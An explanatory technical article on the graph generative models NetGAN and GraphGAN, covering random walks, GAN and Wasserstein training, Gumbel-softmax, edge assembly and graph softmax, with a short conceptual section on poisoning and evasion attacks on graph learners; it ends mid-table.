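# NetGAN and GraphGAN: adversarially trained models of network structure and their use in attacks and evaluation

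## Networks, random walks and generative adversarial training

NetGAN and GraphGAN brought generative adversarial training, a machine-learning technique best known for producing images, to networks such as citations, friendships and web links. Despite their similar names, the two models produce very different outputs. *NetGAN* (Bojchevski, Shchur and colleagues, March 2018) takes one network and generates new ones that resemble it. *GraphGAN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2017) produces a short list of numbers for each node in a network, which other programs can use to guess missing links or sort the nodes into categories. Later researchers used the same kind of training to attack models that learn from networks, and others have asked whether synthetic networks can replace real ones in experiments.

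### A network of six people

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. For example, the nodes could be six people, numbered 1 to 6, with an edge between any two who know each other. Persons 1, 2 and 3 all know one another, and so do 4, 5 and 6. The only people who know each other across the two groups are 3 and 4, so the network has seven edges. A computer can store this network as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node, containing a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Row 3 is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0.

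The two trios are communities, groups of nodes with many edges between them and few edges to nodes outside the group. The other statistics researchers use to compare networks are easy to calculate by hand for an example this small.

| Statistic | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of edges at a node | 3 for nodes 3 and 4, 2 for the others |
| Triangle count | Sets of three nodes that all know one another | 2 |
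| Clustering coefficient | Share of two-step paths whose ends also share an edge: 3 × triangles ÷ two-step paths | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
| Assortativity | Correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge | −0.17 |
| Community density | Share of possible edges that exist | 3 of 3 inside each trio, 1 of 9 between them |
| Characteristic path length | Average length of the shortest route between two nodes | 1.8 steps |

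The literature on NetGAN uses two versions of the clustering coefficient. For Cora-ML, the usual test case, a network of 2,810 machine-learning papers and 7,981 citation links, Bojchevski and colleagues give a coefficient of 0.00273, while Rendsburg, Heidrich and von Luxburg (2020), in *NetGAN without GAN*, give 0.0826 for nearly the same data. The figures differ because the formula in the NetGAN software, as seen in the port *netgan pytorch*, divides by the number of "claws" (a node together with three of its neighbours), whereas the standard definition divides by the number of two-step paths. Using the published counts, three times 2,814 triangles divided by 3.1 million claws is about 0.0027, and divided by 101,872 two-step paths it is about 0.083. On the six-node network the claw version gives 3, although a share cannot exceed 1. Comparisons within the NetGAN paper are still consistent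 because they use the same formula for every model, but its clustering figures cannot be compared with those that follow the standard definition.

A random walk is a sequence of nodes made by stepping repeatedly from a node to one of its neighbours at random. From node 3 the next step leads to 1, 2 or 4 with equal chance, and a short walk might run 1, 2, 3, 4, 6. In the long run the walk visits each node in proportion to its degree and crosses every edge equally often in both directions. Walks also reflect larger structure. A walk can pass between the two trios only along the edge joining nodes 3 and 4, so most short walks stay in the trio where they began, and a large enough sample of them reveals the two communities.

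### Resembling the original without copying it

A graph generative model takes a network and produces new ones with a similar structure. Rendsburg and colleagues mention some uses. A researcher with the brain network of a single Alzheimer's patient could compare perturbed copies of it with the networks of many healthy people, and a climate scientist could check whether a finding still holds after small changes to the network it is based on.

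Similarity alone is a bad test of such a model, because an exact copy of the original network would pass perfectly. Researchers therefore also measure the input overlap, which is the share of the original's edges that reappear in the new network. For example, a new network on the six nodes that keeps five of the seven edges and moves the other two has an input overlap of 71 per cent. The acceptable amount of overlap depends on how the new network will be used.

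Statisticians had written down random graph models for decades before neural networks came into it, and several of these serve as baselines for NetGAN:

- The Erdős–Rényi model gives every pair of nodes an edge with the same probability.
- The configuration model rewires the edges at random while every node keeps its degree.
- The stochastic block model sorts nodes into groups and lets the probability of an edge depend only on the two groups.
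- The degree-corrected block model also gives each node a popularity of its own.
- The exponential random graph model (ERGM) assigns a probability to each whole network from chosen counts, such as its edges, triangles and stars.
- BTER, the block two-level Erdős–Rényi model, packs nodes of similar degree into dense random blocks and then adds edges between blocks until the degrees come out roughly right.

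The degree correction comes from Karrer and Newman's *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks* (2010). They objected that most block models ignore differences in degree, although real networks usually have a few very popular nodes and many obscure ones. *Mixture Models and Networks* (2020) explains that a plain block model fitted to such data often groups nodes by degree. In the notation of *Dynamic degree-corrected blockmodels for social networks* (2017), the correction changes the probability of an edge between node *i* in group *r* and node *j* in group *s* from ω<sub>rs</sub> to θ<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>j</sub>ω<sub>rs</sub>, where θ measures popularity.

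Simple network models can be badly wrong about properties they leave out. An Erdős–Rényi network with as many nodes and edges as Cora-ML would contain about 30 triangles on average, while Cora-ML contains about 2,800. Researchers can extend a model to match the triangle count, but the same problem then arises with other properties it omits, and nobody has a full list of the properties that matter. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that heavy-tailed degree distributions contradicted the models of the time when researchers discovered them. Implicit models are appealing because they learn to produce samples like the data without anyone specifying which properties to preserve.

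### The adversarial game

The best-known implicit models are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in 2014 in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator *G* turns random noise *z* into a fake sample *G*(*z*). The discriminator *D* takes a sample and returns the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side forcing the other to improve. In symbols:

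$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is large when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability of being real, and the second is large when it gives fakes a low probability. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the sum and adjusting the generator to lower it. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>G</sub>(*x*)) for a sample *x*, where *p*<sub>G</sub> is the distribution of the fakes. If a sample is three times as common among the real data as among the fakes, this output is 3/4. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game's optimum is where the two distributions are equal. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every sample and does no better than chance.

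That theorem assumes that the two distributions can be adjusted directly. In practice, training adjusts the weights of neural networks, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the convergence results do not apply in that case. GANs became known for the images they generated.

### Why networks are harder than images

GAN training depends on small changes. If the generator makes a pixel slightly brighter, the discriminator's output changes slightly, and the gradient (the direction and rate of that change) shows how to adjust the generator's weights. A choice of node can't change slightly, because there is nothing between node 4 and node 5. Such a hard choice is a step function, and *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that the slope of a step function is zero almost everywhere. No training signal therefore gets back through the choice to the generator's weights.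 Goodfellow and colleagues had said from the start that GANs could not model discrete data.

One way round this is to replace the hard choice with a soft one during training. The generator computes a score for every candidate, adds random noise to the scores, and converts them into weights that sum to one, say 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. A setting called the temperature controls how close the largest weight is to 1 and the others are to 0. NetGAN uses a version of this method, which is called Gumbel-softmax. *Deep Generative Models for Discrete Genotype Simulation* (2025) describes the same difficulty with genetic data that take only the values 0, 1 and 2. Cutting continuous outputs at thresholds gave poor results, so the paper uses a Gumbel-softmax layer instead.

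GraphGAN instead uses the policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. The generator still makes discrete choices, but the probability of each choice is a smooth function of the generator's weights, so training can raise the probability of choices that the discriminator scored as real and lower that of the rest.

Training data is also scarce. A GAN for faces can learn from many thousands of photographs, but there is only one Cora-ML, and no second citation network drawn from the same distribution. A single example also makes the theoretical optimum of the game less desirable, because a generator that matched the data exactly would return the same network every time. Both models get many training samples from one network by splitting it into small pieces. NetGAN trains on random walks, while GraphGAN trains on the neighbours of each node, which Wang and colleagues treat as draws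 from that node's own distribution over possible neighbours.

The numbering of the nodes is also arbitrary. There are 720 ways to number the six people, and these produce 90 different adjacency matrices that all describe the same acquaintances. A model that learned from the matrices as images would treat them as 90 different images. It would also have to fill in every cell, including the zeros, which make up nearly all of a large network's matrix. Bojchevski and colleagues cite an earlier GAN that generated whole matrices and took more than 60 hours on a graph of 154 nodes. Random walks avoid both problems, because renumbering changes only the labels along a walk, and a walk follows only existing edges.

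### Embeddings, graph neural networks and link prediction

The lists of numbers that GraphGAN returns are node embeddings. An embedding gives each node a vector far shorter than its row in the adjacency matrix, chosen so that related nodes get similar vectors. *Graph Representation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) surveys many ways of learning embeddings. Two of the most popular, DeepWalk and node2vec, also begin with random walks, and they give similar vectors to nodes that appear near each other on many walks. In the six-node network, the vectors for nodes 1 and 2 would be close together and the vector for node 6 would be further away.

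A graph neural network (GNN) starts with numbers that represent each node's features, which for a node representing a paper might be the words the paper contains. In each round, it combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. After two rounds, the result for node 1 also depends on node 4, even though no edge joins them. A graph learner is any model trained on graph data, including GNNs and embedding methods.

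Researchers commonly test graph learners on node classification and link prediction. Node classification means predicting a node's category, such as the subject of a paper, from examples whose category is known. Link prediction means guessing which hidden or future edges exist. To test link prediction, Bojchevski and colleagues hide 15 per cent of a network's edges, a third of them for the final test, and mix these with an equal number of random pairs that have no edge.

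The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the chance that a real edge ranks above a non-edge. If a model gives three hidden edges the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-edges 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the real edge ranks higher in seven of the nine possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Testing on equal numbers of edges and non-edges is easier than finding missing edges in the whole network. In Cora-ML, non-edges outnumber edges by nearly 500 to one, so a model with a high AUC could still return far more false positives than missing edges.

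NetGAN can also be tested on link prediction, which is one reason people confuse it with GraphGAN. *On the Role of Edge Dependency in Graph Generative Models* (Chanpuriya, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2023) lists both as methods of generating graphs. In their own supplement, Bojchevski and colleagues use the name GraphGAN in the caption of a table of NetGAN's results. But GraphGAN's generator only picks likely partners for a given node, and Wang and colleagues themselves say "selects" would be more precise than "generates". One could draw a whole network from its probabilities, but they tested it on link prediction, node classification and recommendation. Results about how realistic NetGAN's networks are don't apply to GraphGAN.

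### Adversarial training and adversarial attacks

The word "adversarial" is similarly confusing because it describes both GANs, in which the adversary is part of the training procedure, and attacks, in which somebody alters data to make a model give wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues already had to distinguish their method from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier fail. An attack can use a GAN, for instance when an attacker trains a generator against a discriminator so that fake nodes pass for real ones. But an attack on a graph learner doesn't have to involve a GAN, and NetGAN is not itself an attack.

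Attacks differ in whether they happen before or after the model is trained. Suppose a payment company trains a GNN to flag fraudulent accounts from the transfers between them. In a poisoning attack, the fraudster makes misleading transfers before the company trains the model, so that it learns false patterns. In an evasion attack, the fraudster adds transfers after training to make the model classify a particular account as legitimate. The two attacks are easy to distinguish with images, because the training images and the image being classified are separate files. But a graph model often trains and predicts on the same network, so a single false edge can serve either purpose, depending on whether the victim retrains the model after the edge is added.

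## How NetGAN learns from random walks and builds a network

NetGAN trains a GAN on many short random walks from the original network and stops training before the GAN imitates them perfectly. It then generates a large batch of new walks, counts how often they step between each pair of nodes, and uses the counts to choose the new network's edges.

### Sampling the training walks

Instead of ordinary random walks, which treat all neighbours alike, NetGAN uses the biased walks that Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, designed for learning node embeddings. These walks are second-order, which means that the next step depends on the previous node as well as the current one. Suppose a walk has just moved from node *t* to node *v*. Each neighbour *x* of *v* receives a weight, and the walk picks among the neighbours in proportion to their weights:

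$$\alpha(t,x) = \begin{cases} 1/p & \text{if } x \text{ is } t \text{ itself} \\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is a neighbour of } t \\ 1/q & \text{if } x \text{ is two steps from } t \end{cases}$$

In the network of six people, a walk that has just gone from node 1 to node 3 can return to 1, move on to 2, or cross to 4 in the other trio. With *p* = 4 and *q* = 0.5, these moves have weights 0.25, 1 and 2, so the walk crosses with probability 2/3.25, or 62 per cent. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 4, the weights are 1, 1 and 0.25, and the probability of crossing falls to 11 per cent. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the ordinary walk.

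Walks stay closer to where they started as *q* increases. Grover and Leskovec illustrated this effect with a network of 77 characters from *Les Misérables*, in which edges join characters who appear together. Embeddings from walks with *q* = 0.5 grouped characters from the same sub-plot, while those from walks with *q* = 2 grouped characters with similar positions in the network, such as those who connect different sub-plots.

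Bojchevski and colleagues chose biased walks because they capture both local and global structure. They tune *p* and *q* separately for each network using Grover and Leskovec's procedure, which tries 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for each. Every walk has 16 nodes. Walks of 20 nodes performed only slightly better on Cora-ML and took more computation.

The neural networks receive each node as a one-hot vector, a list of numbers with a 1 at that node's position and 0 at every other node's position. A walk on Cora-ML is therefore a sequence of 16 vectors, each 2,810 numbers long.

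### Generating a walk

The generator is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. To begin a walk, NetGAN draws a noise vector *z* of 16 random numbers from a normal distribution. Two small neural networks turn *z* into the two vectors that make up the LSTM's initial memory. The LSTM then produces one node after another:

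$$m_0 = g_{\theta'}(z), \qquad (p_t, m_t) = f_\theta(m_{t-1}, v_{t-1}), \qquad v_t \sim \text{Cat}(\text{softmax}(p_t))$$

Here *m*<sub>t</sub> is the memory after step *t*, *p*<sub>t</sub> contains a score for every node in the network, and *v*<sub>t</sub> is the selected node. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The first step has no previous node, so the LSTM receives a vector of zeros instead and selects the starting node from the noise alone.

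In NetGAN, a noise vector sets only the initial memory for one walk, whereas in an image GAN it determines a whole picture. A generated network combines walks from hundreds of thousands of noise vectors. To examine the vector's effect, Bojchevski and colleagues trained a version with only two noise numbers. They divided the possible values into a grid of 400 equally probable regions and built a separate network from the walks generated from each region's values. The networks' degrees and community sizes changed gradually across the grid.

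Bojchevski and colleagues give the generator a memory even though, as they note, each step of a second-order walk depends only on the previous two nodes. They argue that long walks and a memory help the model learn general patterns such as communities, whereas a model with enough capacity could memorise every edge.

### Working with fewer numbers than nodes

An LSTM that handled a separate number for every node at each step would be slow on a large network, so NetGAN's LSTM outputs a short vector *o*<sub>t</sub> of *H* numbers, where *H* is much smaller than the number of nodes *N*. Multiplying this vector by a matrix *W*<sub>up</sub>, with *H* rows and *N* columns, gives a score for each node. A node's score is high when its column of *W*<sub>up</sub> points in a similar direction to *o*<sub>t</sub>. After NetGAN chooses a node, a second matrix, *W*<sub>down</sub>, converts the node's one-hot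 vector into a short vector for the next step. Training adjusts both matrices along with the rest of the generator.

By default, the generator has 40 hidden units and *W*<sub>down</sub> produces vectors of 64 numbers. For Cora-ML, the two matrices then contain about 292,000 numbers, while a table with an entry for every ordered pair of nodes would need 7.9 million.

The projections also limit what the generator can memorise. With 40 numbers it cannot set 2,810 scores independently, so nodes with similar columns receive similar scores at every step. In *Modification of the Graph Generation Process in NetGAN using Node Attributes*, Filip, Bojchevski and colleagues plotted the columns of *W*<sub>up</sub> for Cora-ML and found that papers on the same subject clustered, although NetGAN was not given the subjects. The generator can step between two papers that have no citation link but resemble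 linked pairs. Rendsburg and colleagues later concluded that NetGAN generalises because of such a low-rank approximation, not because of the GAN.

### Choosing a node while keeping the gradient

The generator must commit to one node at each step, but a hard choice blocks the gradient. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed the method that NetGAN uses, the straight-through Gumbel estimator. It makes a hard choice when generating the walk and substitutes a soft one when calculating the gradient:

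$$v_t^* = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{p_t + g}{\tau}\right), \qquad v_t = \text{onehot}(\arg\max v_t^*)$$

The vector *g* contains an independent random number for each node, drawn from the Gumbel distribution. One can compute such a number as −log(−log *u*), where *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. If one adds this noise to the scores and picks the node with the largest sum, the probability of picking each node is exactly its softmax probability under the original scores. Bojchevski and colleagues specify noise with a mean of zero, while Jang and colleagues use the standard form, whose mean is about 0.58. The difference has no effect, because adding the same constant to every score changes neither the chosen node nor the soft weights.

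The number τ is the temperature. The table follows one draw among three candidate nodes at three temperatures.

| | Node A | Node B | Node C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Score (log of the probability) | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.20 | 1.50 | −0.40 |
| Score plus noise | −0.31 | 0.30 | −2.70 |
| Soft weights at τ = 5 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Soft weights at τ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
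| Soft weights at τ = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The walk moves to node B at every temperature, because dividing all the sums by the same number does not change which is largest. The temperature affects only the gradient. At τ = 5 the soft weights vary smoothly but approximate the choice of B poorly. At τ = 0.5 they approximate it better, but the gradients vary more from one draw to the next. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a smaller temperature gives low bias but high variance. NetGAN starts at 1.0 and multiplies the temperature by 0.995 every 500 iterations until it reaches 0.5, which takes nearly 70,000 iterations.

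The hard choice also gives the generator's output the same form as real walks, which consist of one-hot vectors. If the output were soft vectors, a discriminator could recognise them as fake without learning anything about the network. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) warn in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that a discriminator trained with the ordinary GAN loss may quickly learn to reject everything that is not one-hot, and then give the generator meaningless gradients.

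### The discriminator and the Wasserstein loss

NetGAN's discriminator is another LSTM, with 30 hidden units and its own down-projection to 32 numbers. It reads the 16 nodes of a walk in order and outputs a single number. Bojchevski and colleagues describe this number in their paper as the probability that the walk is real, but on their conference poster they call the discriminator a "critic" that outputs a plausibility score. The poster's description is more accurate, because NetGAN's loss function does not confine the output to between 0 and 1.

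That loss comes from *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which measures the difference between real and fake samples by the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the work of moving some probability is its amount multiplied by the distance it travels. Suppose all the real samples are at 0 on a line and all the fakes are at 5. The distance is 5, and it falls to 4 if the generator moves its fakes to 4. The divergence behind the original GAN objective has the same value in both cases because the real and fake samples never overlap, so it provides no signal that the generator has improved.

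The discriminator learns by minimising the following loss, in the version by Gulrajani and colleagues:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim p_G}[D(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x}) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

The first two terms are lowest when real walks score far above fake walks. The generator is trained to raise the scores of its fake walks. With these two terms alone, the discriminator could lower its loss without limit by scaling up all its scores. The earth mover's distance requires a discriminator whose score changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between samples. This is called the Lipschitz constraint.

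*Wasserstein GAN* enforced the constraint by clipping the discriminator's weights to a narrow range. Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipping made discriminators learn overly simple functions and caused gradients to vanish or explode. They replaced clipping with the third term, the gradient penalty, which pushes the slope of the score towards 1 at points *x̂* picked at random on straight lines between real and fake samples. For walks, each such point is a blend of a real walk and a fake one. If the real walk has node 2 in some position and the fake has node 5, a point 30 per cent of the way from the real walk to the fake has 0.7 in that position's entry for node 2 and 0.3 in its entry for node 5. The discriminator can score this blend, even though no actual walk looks like it, because its input is a table of numbers.

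Gulrajani and colleagues tested the penalty mainly on images. They trained 200 randomly chosen GAN designs with each loss and counted how many reached various levels of image quality. At a middling level, 147 designs succeeded only with the new loss, 42 with both, and none with only the ordinary loss. Their text experiment is closer to NetGAN's task. A generator of 32-character sequences learned some of the statistics of English with the new loss, and they could not get comparable results with the ordinary one.

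NetGAN keeps the original penalty weight of λ = 10 and updates the discriminator five times for each generator update. Bojchevski and colleagues say this kind of training "prevents mode collapse", in which a generator produces only a few kinds of sample. In NetGAN, this would mean that the walks cover only a few parts of the network. *Wasserstein GAN* claims only that its loss drastically reduces the problem.

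### Why training stops early

If the generator's walks matched the real ones exactly, they would follow only the original edges, and NetGAN would normally rebuild the original network. A better discriminator score therefore doesn't always mean a more useful generator, so NetGAN needs a separate rule for when to stop training.

The amount of copying is the input overlap. If *E* is the set of edges in the original network and *Ê* the set in the generated one, then

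$$\text{input overlap} = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|E|}$$

Bojchevski and colleagues call this quantity edge overlap. When the two networks have the same number of edges, it is also the share of the new network's edges that are in the original.

Their first stopping rule uses link prediction on the hidden edges that they do not reserve for the final test. Every 500 iterations, they count the steps between each pair of nodes in a million recently generated walks (15 million steps) and check whether the hidden edges have higher counts than the non-edges. Training stops after five checks without improvement. A generator that has learned broader patterns will sometimes step along edges that were not in its training data. If it had only memorised the training edges, it would never do so, and hidden edges and non-edges would all have a count of zero, giving an AUC of 0.5.

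Under the second rule, the user sets a target overlap with the input network, and training stops when a network built from the current walks reaches it. Bojchevski and colleagues found that the overlap rose smoothly during training on Cora-ML, so a user can choose how closely the generated network imitates the input.

The two rules can stop training at quite different points. On Cora-ML, the link-prediction rule stopped training at an overlap of 39 per cent, and Bojchevski and colleagues also report results at a chosen overlap of 52 per cent. On Citeseer, another citation network, the figures were 42 and 76 per cent. A statistic from a generated network means little unless the overlap is also reported, because a model can look more realistic just by training for longer and copying more edges.

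### From walks to a network

After training, the generator produces a much larger set of walks, typically 500,000. NetGAN counts how many times the walks go from each node *i* to each node *j* and stores the counts in the score matrix *S*. Link prediction can use these scores directly, but building a new network requires deciding whether each pair of nodes is connected.

Walks may step from node 1 to node 2 more often than from 2 to 1, so the counts for the two directions can differ. Because the edges are undirected, NetGAN gives both directions the larger count, *s*<sub>ij</sub> = *s*<sub>ji</sub> = max(*s*<sub>ij</sub>, *s*<sub>ji</sub>). The following example has four nodes.

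| Pair | Steps forward | Steps back | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 34 | 31 | 34 | 56% |
| 2–3 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 20% |
| 1–3 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 16% |
| 3–4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8% |

Suppose the new network should have three edges. Keeping the three pairs with the highest scores, 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3, would leave node 4 with no edges. Real networks have many nodes like node 4, which the walks rarely visit because they have few neighbours. The problem is worse because NetGAN cannot control where its walks start, so Bojchevski and colleagues expect some high-degree nodes to appear too often.

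Drawing edges at random in proportion to their scores only partly prevents isolated nodes. The edge 3–4 has a score of 5 out of a total of 61. If NetGAN drew three different edges this way, it would still leave node 4 isolated 55 per cent of the time.

NetGAN instead draws edges in two steps:

1. Every node *i* receives at least one edge. NetGAN picks a partner *j* for it with probability *s*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>v</sub> *s*<sub>iv</sub>, the pair's share of the scores in that node's own row.
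2. NetGAN draws further edges from all the remaining pairs, in proportion to their scores, until the network has the desired number.

In the example, node 4's row has only one score above zero, so the first step picks node 3 with probability 5/5 and guarantees the edge 3–4. For the other nodes, the first step has more than one possible result. For node 1, it picks node 2 with probability 34/44 and node 3 with probability 10/44. *A Systematic Survey on Deep Generative Models for Graph Generation* (2020) describes only the draw in proportion to the total score, so a program that followed its description would not guarantee node 4 an edge.

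A drawback of the guarantee is that it makes some edges far more likely to be included than their overall scores suggest. The edge 3–4 has only 8 per cent of the total score but is certain to be included. On Cora-ML the first step can supply at most 2,810 of the 7,981 edges, so the second step supplies about two thirds or more.

Even when every node has an edge, the network may not be connected. In the six-person network, everyone could receive a partner within their own trio. If the second step then did not add the edge between 3 and 4, the network would be two separate groups.

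### Default settings

Bojchevski and colleagues write that most of NetGAN's settings matter little within a reasonable range, and that walk length is the main exception. Later studies have not always used the values in their paper. *GraphDCA* (2022), which compares the nodes of real and synthetic networks, took its NetGAN settings from the paper or the official code, but its values are quite different from the paper's.

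| Setting | Bojchevski and colleagues | *GraphDCA* |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes per walk | 16 | 16 |
| Discriminator updates per generator update | 5 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Starting temperature | 1 | 5 |
| Factor for lowering the temperature | 0.995 | 0.99998 |
| Iterations between stopping checks | 500 | 2,000 |
| Checks without improvement before stopping | 5 | 20 |
| Walks used to build the score matrix | 500,000 (typical) | 60,000 |

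Two studies that report results for "NetGAN" may therefore have trained it quite differently. The number of walks, shown in the last row, is especially important. On a network the size of Cora-ML, 500,000 walks provide an average of about 940 steps per edge, while 60,000 provide about 113, so the scores of rarely visited edges will be much noisier with 60,000 walks.

### Limits of the design

NetGAN learns from a single network. It ignores the direction of edges and does not use information about the nodes, such as the words in a paper or the age of a person. Bojchevski and colleagues leave networks with several kinds of node, and collections of small networks such as molecules, to future work. Later researchers have extended the method to some other cases. One version, mentioned in the survey of graph generators, generates walks through both space and time.

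The set of nodes is also fixed. Each node has its own column in *W*<sub>up</sub> and its own row in *W*<sub>down</sub>, so NetGAN cannot generate a network with more nodes than the original. It has no learned weights for a node that joins later, and even a small change to the network requires retraining from scratch.

Filip and colleagues tried to remove this restriction by having a neural network calculate each node's row and column from its attributes. They trained it on smaller versions of Cora-ML, added the missing papers, and measured how accurately a classifier could identify the papers' subjects from the generated walks. With half the nodes missing during training, accuracy was 0.691, compared with 0.701 for a much simpler method that copied the numbers of the most similar known paper. In a separate test on the full network, replacing the learned matrices with calculated ones lowered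 the link-prediction AUC from 0.949 to 0.876. The design can therefore handle new nodes, but it was somewhat less accurate than the original NetGAN in these experiments.

Large networks are also difficult because the walks must visit every part of the network often enough to give reliable counts. On PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, raising the number of walks from 500,000 to 100 million increased the link-prediction AUC from 0.87 to 0.93. Many computers can generate walks in parallel, but the total work is still 200 times as large. Bojchevski and colleagues suggest letting the user specify each walk's starting node, which would spread the walks more evenly.

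*Can NetGAN be improved on short random walks?* (2019) started the walks in dense parts of the network instead of at random. This improved link prediction for walks of two to four nodes, but the advantage shrank as the walks became longer, so the change is unlikely to help much at NetGAN's usual length of 16.

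## How GraphGAN learns which nodes are connected

GraphGAN also learns from a single network, but it works with pairs of nodes instead of walks. For each node, a generator picks plausible neighbours, and a discriminator estimates whether an edge joins each pair. After training, users keep the generator's vectors, one for each node.

Wang and colleagues designed GraphGAN to combine two existing approaches to embedding. Generative methods such as DeepWalk treat a node's neighbours as draws from a hidden distribution and adjust the node vectors to make those draws probable. Discriminative methods learn to classify pairs of nodes as linked or unlinked. GraphGAN uses the first approach in its generator and the second in its discriminator.

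### The objective and the discriminator

Write *p*<sub>true</sub>(*v*|*c*) for the hidden distribution of node *c*'s connections, *G*(*v*|*c*) for the probability that the generator picks *v* when given *c*, and *D*(*v*,*c*) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an edge joins them. The objective is the original GAN objective added up over every node *c*:

$$\min_G \max_D \sum_{c} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_{\text{true}}(\cdot|c)}[\log D(v,c)] + \mathbb{E}_{v \sim G(\cdot|c)}[\log(1 - D(v,c))] \Big)$$

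In the network of six people, the real samples for node 3 are its neighbours 1, 2 and 4. If the generator picks node 5 for node 3, the discriminator receives the pair 3–5 as a fake. The published algorithm also allows the generator to pick node 4, in which case the discriminator receives the pair 3–4 both as real and as fake.

The discriminator has a vector *d*<sub>v</sub> for each node and no other weights. It scores a pair by their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

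$$D(v,c) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-d_v \cdot d_c)}$$

An inner product of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. Each training step changes only the pair's two vectors, increasing their inner product if the pair is real and reducing it if the pair is fake.

The GraphGAN paper misprints the update formula for fake pairs, giving 1 − log *D* where the objective requires log(1 − *D*). Here *D* is the discriminator's score for the pair. Both versions lower this score, but the printed one has the strongest effect on pairs that the discriminator already rejects, while the correct one has less effect as the score approaches zero.

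### Training the generator with the policy gradient

The generator has its own vector *g*<sub>v</sub> for each node, and Wang and colleagues adjust these vectors with the policy gradient. For a single node *c*, the part of the objective that depends on the generator is the sum of *G*(*v*|*c*) log(1 − *D*(*v*,*c*)) over all candidates *v*. The discriminator stays fixed during this step, so only *G* changes. The gradient of *G* equals *G* times the gradient of log *G*, which turns the gradient of the sum into an average over the generator's own choices:

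$$\nabla_{\theta_G} V = \sum_c \mathbb{E}_{v \sim G(\cdot|c)}\big[\nabla_{\theta_G} \log G(v|c)\, \log(1 - D(v,c))\big]$$

The program can estimate this average by drawing some nodes from the generator and looking up their discriminator scores. Wang and colleagues draw 20 for each node.

Suppose the generator gives three candidates a probability of 1/3 each, and their discriminator scores *D* are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. To lower the objective, training raises the log-probability of each sampled candidate with a weight of −log(1 − *D*), which gives weights of 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11. All three weights are positive, but the probabilities must sum to 1, so on average the first candidate gains probability and the other two lose it because they are pushed up less. Wang and colleagues describe this more loosely, as unconvincing candidates tugging the generator away from themselves.

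### Graph softmax

The simplest generator would take the inner product of *g*<sub>c</sub> with every other node's vector and apply a softmax. Wang and colleagues reject this because every update would involve all the nodes, which is slow on a large network, and because the formula would ignore how far apart two nodes are. Their replacement, graph softmax, restricts the generator to short walks along existing edges.

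The program first runs a breadth-first search from *c*. It visits *c*'s neighbours, then their unvisited neighbours, and so on, recording the edge by which it first reached each node. These edges form a tree with *c* as its root, in which every node is as close to *c* as it is in the network. At any node *v* in the tree, the probability of stepping to an adjacent tree node *u* is a softmax over *v*'s parent and children only. Wang and colleagues call this the relevance probability:

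$$p_c(u|v) = \frac{\exp(g_u \cdot g_v)}{\sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}_c(v)} \exp(g_w \cdot g_v)}$$

To pick a node, the generator walks from *c*, choosing each step with these probabilities, until it turns back to the node it just came from. It selects the node where it turned back. A walk that reaches a leaf (a node without children) has to turn back there. Training then updates the vectors of the nodes on the path and of those directly attached to it.

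If the path from *c* to *v* runs through the nodes *r*<sub>0</sub> = *c*, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>m</sub> = *v*, the probability of selecting *v* is the probability of walking out along the path and then turning back:

$$G(v|c) = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{m} p_c(r_j|r_{j-1})\right) p_c(r_{m-1}|r_m)$$

For example, suppose the root *c* has two children, *a* and *b*, and *a* has one child, *d*. The walk goes from *c* to *a* with probability 0.6 and to *b* with probability 0.4. The table gives the results for two probabilities of continuing from *a* to *d*.

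| Node selected | Distance from *c* | Walk | *a* to *d* has probability 0.5 | *a* to *d* has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | *c* to *a*, then back | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
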